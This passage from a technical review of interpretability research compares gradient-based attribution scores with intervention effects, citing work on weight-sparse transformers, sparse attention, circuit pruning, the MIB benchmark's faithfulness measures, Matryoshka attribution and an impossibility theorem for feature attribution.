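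The extra losses train each layer to make its own progress towards the prediction, which should make backup components less likely. In the supervised model, 26% of predictions settled within the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control. Kerce then deleted pairs of attention heads and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Task | Cases | With extra losses | Control |
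|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving capital letters | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Pronoun puzzles that need world knowledge | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% |

The effects are 5 to 23 times larger in the supervised model. Kerce concludes that the extra losses expose functions that redundancy hides in the control.

The ratios are not very reliable. The factor of 23 compares two averages whose 95% confidence intervals both include zero. The difference in spread is clearer. The effects on individual puzzles had a standard deviation of 6.32 percentage points in the supervised model and 0.63 in the control, so some of the supervised model's predictions depended heavily on the deleted heads. For capital letters, a figure in the same paper gives −2.7% and −0.7% instead of the values in the table.

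The effects in the control could also be small because Kerce deleted the same numbered heads in both models, and separately trained models may use different heads for the same task. In the control, deleting a different pair of heads changed the gender answers by −3.3%, more than the −2.0% in the supervised model. The control may therefore handle gender in other heads, without being more redundant. All the deleted heads were in the last layer, with only one MLP after them, so the rest of the model had little opportunity to compensate.

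If the extra losses reduce redundancy, gradient scores should miss fewer important components. But gradients don't necessarily predict larger effects more accurately.

### Mostly zero weights

Other designs try to reduce superposition. One early attempt changed the MLP's activation function so that more neurons each responded to a single concept. According to Barez and colleagues, its main limitation was that normalisation let the superposition move elsewhere.

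Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (OpenAI, 2025) restrict the connections in a transformer in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. About one weight in 1,000 remains in their sparsest models, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream.

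Sparse weights give individual entries of the residual stream a special status that they lack in ordinary models, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights non-zero. Training therefore favours storing a concept in one entry or a few. Sparse weights also remove most of the connections that could cause interference, a benefit that *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* emphasises.

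Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and all were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of single residual entries) that could still do the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance.

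The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. At the opening quotation mark, an early MLP computes two values. One detects a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find that mark and copies the second to the end of the string. One can read both the source position and the copied feature directly from the weights.

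Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. For a given total number of parameters, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best dense ones.

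The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, by training the sparse model together with maps between the two models' vectors. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and carried that change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

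Gao and colleagues used gradient attribution only as a baseline for choosing the nodes of a circuit. The learned masks produced much smaller circuits at every target loss, so even in a sparse model, the nodes with the highest gradient scores evidently don't necessarily form a compact circuit. The study did not test whether the scores predict the effects of interventions better in sparse models than in dense ones.

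### Small circuits can be misleading

The learned masks are also an imperfect standard. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on simple stories. The sparse versions had 0.5 to 1.3 million non-zero weights. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third task, the advantage was smaller and appeared in only two of the three sparse models.

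Drori then applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. So pruning can assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned to do.

In one circuit for the sensible task, the attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only at names. An attribution based on this circuit would not show how the full model finds the right position.

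Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". All the training examples had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts. Many of the successful runs produced circuits that used the second rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

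Normalisation is part of the problem. Pruning shortens the final vector, and normalisation then enlarges whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can produce a confident answer. When Drori kept the normalisation divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger, but some still failed on names of the same gender. Drori also replaced the removed nodes with zeros instead of averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful. The results are therefore evidence against this pruning method rather than sparse training.

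In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights rather than circuits. They delete a weight, find the text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applies must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25%.

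On new text, 15.0% of the sampled non-zero weights reliably passed the test in the model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% did in one of Drori's sparse models. Only 1.5% passed in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. This is better evidence that sparse training makes connections easier to understand, because it doesn't depend on pruning. Most non-zero weights still failed, though some may follow rules too complex for the test's short descriptions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the rules by deleting weights and did not use gradient attribution.

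### Sparse attention

Restricting attention addresses mixing across positions more directly and costs much less. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from an existing model and add a gate to every attention connection:

head_t = Σ_s G_{t,s} A_{t,s} W x_s

Each gate G_{t,s} is 0 or 1. Unlike a small attention weight, a closed gate blocks a connection completely. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss close to a chosen target.

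| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. In GPT-2, a head has far fewer than one open connection per position on average, so it copies nothing for most positions.

Of these studies, the one by Draye and colleagues comes closest to testing gradient attribution. They trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and the sparse GPT-2, computed gradient-based attribution graphs for both, and measured how much each attention component contributed to the connections between latents. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. The time to compute each graph fell from several hours to several minutes because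 closed connections contribute exactly zero.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the attribution from the latents for "large" to the answer "small". In the original model, reaching the same share took more than forty heads. With so few routes, positive and negative contributions have fewer places to cancel, and a person can inspect each route.

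Draye and colleagues did not check whether these scores are better than the original model's at predicting the effects of changing the latents. Hard gates could make one kind of error worse, because the ordinary gradient through a closed gate is zero even though a large enough change to the query or key could open it. A large patch can redirect a saturated attention head in a similar way.

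## Checking attribution scores against interventions

A researcher can check an attribution score by removing or replacing the scored part, rerunning the model, and comparing the predicted change in the output with the actual change. For a gradient score on a single component, the predicted change is g · δ and the actual change is the patching effect Δ.

How well attribution scores agree with the effects measured by intervening depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the two had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers. For one type of perturbation, it predicted the largest positive effect, while the measured effect was negative.

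### What the tests can get wrong

A mismatch between an attribution score and an intervention does not always mean the score is wrong. Many tests delete image patches or words, which gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that inserting a single patch into a blank image has the same problem. It also removes the surrounding patches that the model would normally combine with it.

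The order in which features are removed also matters. When two features are redundant, as in y = min(1, f_1 + f_2), the one removed second seems to account for the whole effect.

Other components can also compensate for a deleted one. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the output M, and a backup head adds 2 only when the first head is missing. Deleting the first head then lowers M by just 1. A gradient score of 3 correctly gives the head's contribution in the unchanged model, but it looks like an error when compared with the drop of 1.

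A problem is harder to notice when the score and the test agree but both mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when patching a single direction. Suppose a two-entry vector is (1, 0) for one kind of prompt and (−1, 0) for another. The first entry differs between the two kinds, but later layers do not use it. The output is M = 2x_2, where x_2 is the second entry and is 0 on all normal prompts.

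Patching (−1, 0) along the diagonal, using the strength from (1, 0), gives (0, 1) and raises M from 0 to 2. The gradient predicts this change exactly. A researcher might conclude that the model stores the difference along the diagonal and uses it, although that difference never affects the output on a normal prompt. Patching the whole vector would reveal the mistake, because (1, 0) also gives M = 0. The risk is therefore greatest with attribution scores for chosen directions, including the latents of sparse autoencoders.

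### The faithfulness curve

Tests on sets of components avoid some of these problems, but they need a rule for combining results from sets of different sizes. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, measures faithfulness(k), the share of the full effect that remains when only the k highest-scoring components keep their clean behaviour. It measures this at several sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them, and draws a curve through the results. The benchmark covers 12 task-model combinations across four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing a sentence with the right name.

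Two numbers summarise the curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding components that help the model do a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on that task, including unwanted behaviour.

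The two measures can give high scores to very different rankings. If three components contribute −5, +4 and +3 to an output and their effects add up, the full effect is 2, so the +4 component alone has a faithfulness of 4/2 = 2.

| Order of inclusion | One component | Two components | All three | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By signed effect: +4, +3, −5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| By absolute effect: −5, +4, +3 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.83 | 1.83 |

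Both rankings use the exact effects, but one has a high CPR and the other has a negative CPR. A CPR above 1 means the selected components favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because the ranking leaves out components that oppose that answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding important components with negative effects, as in the second row.

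The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. In their study of neurons, Arora and colleagues found that relevance patching had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two. In a later comparison using CPR, it did much worse than several other methods, although that comparison ranked whole components instead of the connections between them.

### Learning a ranking

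The later comparison is in *Matryoshka Attribution*, where Arora and colleagues learn the ranking directly. Each component H has a score s_H that starts at 0. A training step has four parts.

1. Choose a random number k of components to keep, and a random pair of prompts.
2. Turn the scores into weights α_H = σ(s_H + c), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and choose the constant c so that the weights add up to k.
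3. Run the model with each component's output set to α_H times its current value plus (1 − α_H) times its value on the contrasting prompt.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and update them.

With three components, scores of 2, 0 and −1, and k = 1, the weights are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. Because k changes at every step, training produces one ranking that has to work at all sizes. Earlier mask-learning methods fix the size in advance or control it with a penalty, and need a separate run for each size.

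The method still uses gradients, but it computes them while other components are partly replaced. A redundant component can therefore gain credit when its substitute is missing. In expectation, the first update is a version of integrated gradients that gives the most weight to the middle of the path and subtracts the average score. Later updates depend on what has been learned so far.

A version of the method that scores connections averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, while the runner-up averaged 1.95. These are CPR values, so the selected connections made the model's preference for the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes, several times as strong as in the full model. The mask was trained to maximise that preference, whereas a gradient method estimates the effects of changes without optimising the result. The lead is therefore strong evidence that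 the method finds connections that support the answer, but much weaker evidence that its scores describe how the unmodified model works.

For whole attention heads and MLPs, the table shows average CPR over the 12 combinations in the benchmark's validation set.

| How the components are ranked | CPR |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.25 |
| Exact patching, restoring one clean value at a time | 0.28 |
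| Gradient × input | 0.46 |
| Exact patching, inserting one contrasting value at a time | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

Gradient × input here means attribution patching. In 7 of the 12 combinations, it scored between 0.25 and 0.32, little or no better than a random order. Its ranking differed from Matryoshka attribution's mainly for MLPs, not attention heads. AttnLRP, which corrects the backward pass, did almost three times as well with the same number of passes per example.

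Surprisingly, exact patching ranked components less well than integrated gradients did, even though it has no approximation error. Restoring a single component probably has little effect when the components it works with still have their contrasting values. Part of the shortfall of gradient methods on this benchmark must therefore come from scoring components one at a time, which a more accurate gradient would not fix.

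### Neurons and latents at individual positions

Arora and colleagues also scored smaller units in Llama 3.1 8B, namely MLP neurons and the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. They used four subject–verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks, and scored each unit separately at every position. They also scored the autoencoders' errors separately.

Compactness is meant to address two weaknesses of CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. Large circuits also dominate the area under the faithfulness curve. A random ordering of components scores about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 between half of the components and all of them. Compactness is the share of prompts on which the model still prefers the right answer to the contrasting one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale,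 which gives small circuits much more weight.

Each cell gives the average CPR over the eight tasks, followed by compactness. Random rankings score 0.20 to 0.26 on CPR and at most about 0.03 on compactness.

| Scored units | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLPs | 0.66 / 0.24 | 1.14 / 0.50 | 1.09 / 0.44 | 1.45 / 0.51 |
| Neurons | 1.49 / 0.48 | 1.47 / 0.60 | 1.63 / 0.54 | 6.22 / 0.56 |
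| Neurons and heads | 1.33 / 0.46 | 1.30 / 0.60 | 1.65 / 0.55 | 6.25 / 0.55 |
| SAE latents | 1.13 / 0.45 | 1.20 / 0.57 | – | 5.83 / 0.47 |

Gradient × input reaches 46% of the Matryoshka CPR value for whole components, 24% for neurons and 19% for latents. On compactness, however, integrated gradients is slightly ahead of the learned ranking for the smaller units. When Arora and colleagues trained the mask on small circuits more often, its compactness rose to 0.62 for neurons and 0.58 for latents, but its CPR fell to about 3.9 and 3.7. Most of the learned ranking's CPR advantage seems to come from large circuits that leave out opposing units.

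Using SAE latents instead of neurons does not bring plain gradients closer to integrated gradients or the learned ranking. Plain gradients trail integrated gradients by 0.12 in compactness for both neurons and latents. In CPR, they trail the learned ranking by a slightly larger fraction of its score for latents than for neurons. Using neurons instead of whole components makes a larger difference. On the arithmetic tasks, gradient × input had a CPR of 0.14 for whole components, which is lower than a random order, but between 1.00 and 1.60 for neurons.

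This fits the idea that scores for large units hide opposite effects inside them, although the comparison also changes the number of units and separates positions. Even for neurons, plain gradients were much weaker on arithmetic than on grammar, with an average compactness of 0.34 on arithmetic and 0.62 on grammar. Integrated gradients scored 0.52 on arithmetic and 0.68 on grammar, so finer units evidently don't remove non-linearity. The experiment used latents of MLP outputs, and latents of the residual stream might give a different result.

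### Scores that explain a different model

Two studies from October 2026 tested attribution scores for residual-stream latents and seem to reach opposite conclusions. In the first, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a linear classifier and a small MLP on sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. Each classifier used the latents at the last position of layer 7 in GPT-2 small to predict whether a review was positive, and both were right about three quarters of the time.

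They then explained these classifiers with gradient × input, integrated gradients and SHAP, which switches features from their baseline to their actual values and averages each feature's effect over the possible orders. To test the scores, they strengthened 116 latents one at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's own logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". The table gives the scores' rank correlations with the size of this change and with its signed value.

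| Score | Linear classifier: size | Linear classifier: sign | MLP classifier: size | MLP classifier: sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Classifier weights | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.01 | – |

For the MLP classifier, the three attribution methods agreed much better with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them predicts the effect of an intervention.

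The low correlations are not clear evidence against gradients, however. The scores explain a classifier trained on GPT-2's latents, while the interventions measure how GPT-2 itself uses them. A classifier can rely on a latent that GPT-2 does not use.

Averaging also makes the signs of the scores unreliable. With a linear classifier, all three methods give latent j the score w_j (x_j − b_j), where w_j is its weight, x_j its strength in the sentence being scored, and b_j its average strength over 100 baseline sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these scores over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset. The average of x_j should then be close to b_j, so the sign of the averaged score is mostly sampling noise. This doesn't affect the weights, which may explain their correlation of 0.41.

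When Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted latents instead of strengthening them, scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of the effect better than averaged scores did. Among active latents, the correlations for the linear classifier were 0.14 for individual sentences and −0.31 for averaged scores. Averaged scores predicted the size of the effect slightly better.

They also edited sentences so that the cause of the change was known. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP scores distinguished the affected latents from the others fairly well (AUROC 0.79, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents.

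### Gradients of the model's own output

The other October study, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, differentiates the log-probability of the model's own answer. It covers GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with one residual-stream SAE each, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, antonyms and simple sums. For each latent, the researchers compared two predictions. One came from a probe, a linear regression of the output on the latent's direction at the final position. The other was the average of g · δ, where δ is the intervention's change to the model's vectors.

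The difference between the predictions splits exactly into three terms:

probe prediction − gradient prediction = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises because a regression slope across prompts can differ from the gradient at each prompt. If an output is flat near strengths 0 and 4 but rises by 1 between them, the regression slope is 1/4 and both gradients are 0.

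The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's input varies together with something else that affects the output. In the paper's example, two entries always have the same value, and the model uses only the second. A probe on the first entry has a slope of 1, but steering that entry has no effect. The same thing can happen when attention copies a feature to another position, because the probe may read one copy while the model uses the other.

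The covariance term is nonzero when the size of the edit varies with the gradient across prompts. Suppose a latent has strengths of 0 and 4 on two prompts, where the gradients along its direction are 0 and 1. Deleting it has an average predicted effect of (0 − 4)/2 = −2, but multiplying the average edit, −2, by the average gradient, 1/2, gives −1. The covariance is the difference, −2 − (−1) = −1. Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, so this term is zero.

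For latents chosen by an established feature-importance method, the median gradient prediction was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model. Small steering steps matched the gradient almost perfectly, but this mainly confirms that the researchers computed the gradients correctly, because any smooth function matches its gradient over a small enough step.

Deleting latents is a more demanding test. Among deletions with a nonzero effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign 91% to 97% of the time and the probe 17% to 35%. The probe scored low partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the latents had a noticeable gradient prediction but a probe prediction near zero. Almost all of these latents were never active at the final position, which is the only position the probe uses.

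The gradient also helped choose latents. At a steering strength based on each latent's highest observed activation, it ranked the most effective latent first in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with three for the feature-importance method and one for the probe. At five times that strength, the effect of most latents differed from the gradient prediction by more than half the predicted size.

The two studies are compatible. A gradient of the model's own output can predict the effects of modest interventions well, while a gradient of a separate classifier can be accurate for that classifier but provide little information about the model.

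### Patching individual image patches

Izadi and colleagues score the parts of an image with activation patching instead of gradients. They run a vision transformer on the image and on a blank one. For each image patch, they insert the vectors of that patch and its immediate neighbours into the blank run. The resulting score for the target class is the patch's attribution. One extra forward pass can handle all patches, because each gets its own copy of the class token.

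The depth of the intervention matters because attention mixes information across positions. Izadi and colleagues insert vectors at layers from the first to about two thirds of the way through the network. In early layers, attention mostly combines patches of the same object, while in later layers it brings in more of the background. Inserting vectors beyond the intermediate layers made the scores less faithful.

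One test of the ranking revealed the highest-scoring parts of a blurred image first, and a separate test deleted those parts first. The table gives the area under the class-score curve from the first test minus the area from the second, so higher is better. IxG+ is an improved version of gradient × input. Grad-CAM weights activation maps by their gradients.

| Model | IxG+ | IxG+ with LibraGrad | Grad-CAM | Activation patching |
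|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | −5.5 | 19.2 | 21.4 | 30.8 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 8.7 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 41.5 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 5.3 | 14.2 | 26.7 | 37.0 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 12.9 | 35.8 | 30.4 | 33.3 |

Activation patching did best on three of the four models, often by a wide margin. The corrected gradient did best on DeiT3 and was slightly ahead on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images (20.7 compared with 20.3). Much of the weakness of IxG+ therefore comes from its backward pass.

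The scores measure whether a patch's vectors are enough on their own to suggest the class, not whether the prediction needs that patch. This difference may explain part of the disagreement with gradients. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of real and blank vectors is not a normal state for the model, although they saw no harm to performance. Their main test also deletes and inserts parts of images, so it has the same flaws they criticise in other attribution methods.

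### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods with two common properties, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near a given input. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Completeness means that the scores sum to the output's change from the baseline. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is the same as if its function were the whole model.

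An attribution score that satisfies completeness can't by itself show how the output responds to a small change in the input. Suppose there is one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and three functions that each equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first is a straight line. The second reaches 1 halfway and stays flat. The third rises to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1. Completeness forces the score to be 1 for all three. Yet raising the input slightly increases the output of the first function, leaves the second unchanged and should lower the third further. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because each one's score then depends only on the two end values of its own function.

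The theorem concerns what can happen in a sufficiently flexible class of models, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients is no better than guessing on a particular language model. In the benchmark results above, integrated gradients often does far better than a random order. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient × activation in general, because that method isn't complete for non-linear functions. A plain gradient distinguishes the three functions above, but it can still fail for larger changes.

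Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution. The first is that the method has neither of the properties the theorem assumes. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because the constant c shifts to compensate, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. The method also isn't linear. With a single component, the weight must equal k whatever the score is, so the score stays at 0.

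They consider the second reason more important. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend optimising directly for the task an explanation is meant to serve, and a learned mask does this. The user has to specify the task as a loss function, and the ranking is only good for that task. Avoiding the theorem's assumptions doesn't guarantee correct scores. A ranking trained to keep an answer likely as other components are replaced may still mispredict the effect of strengthening a single component in an otherwise unchanged model.
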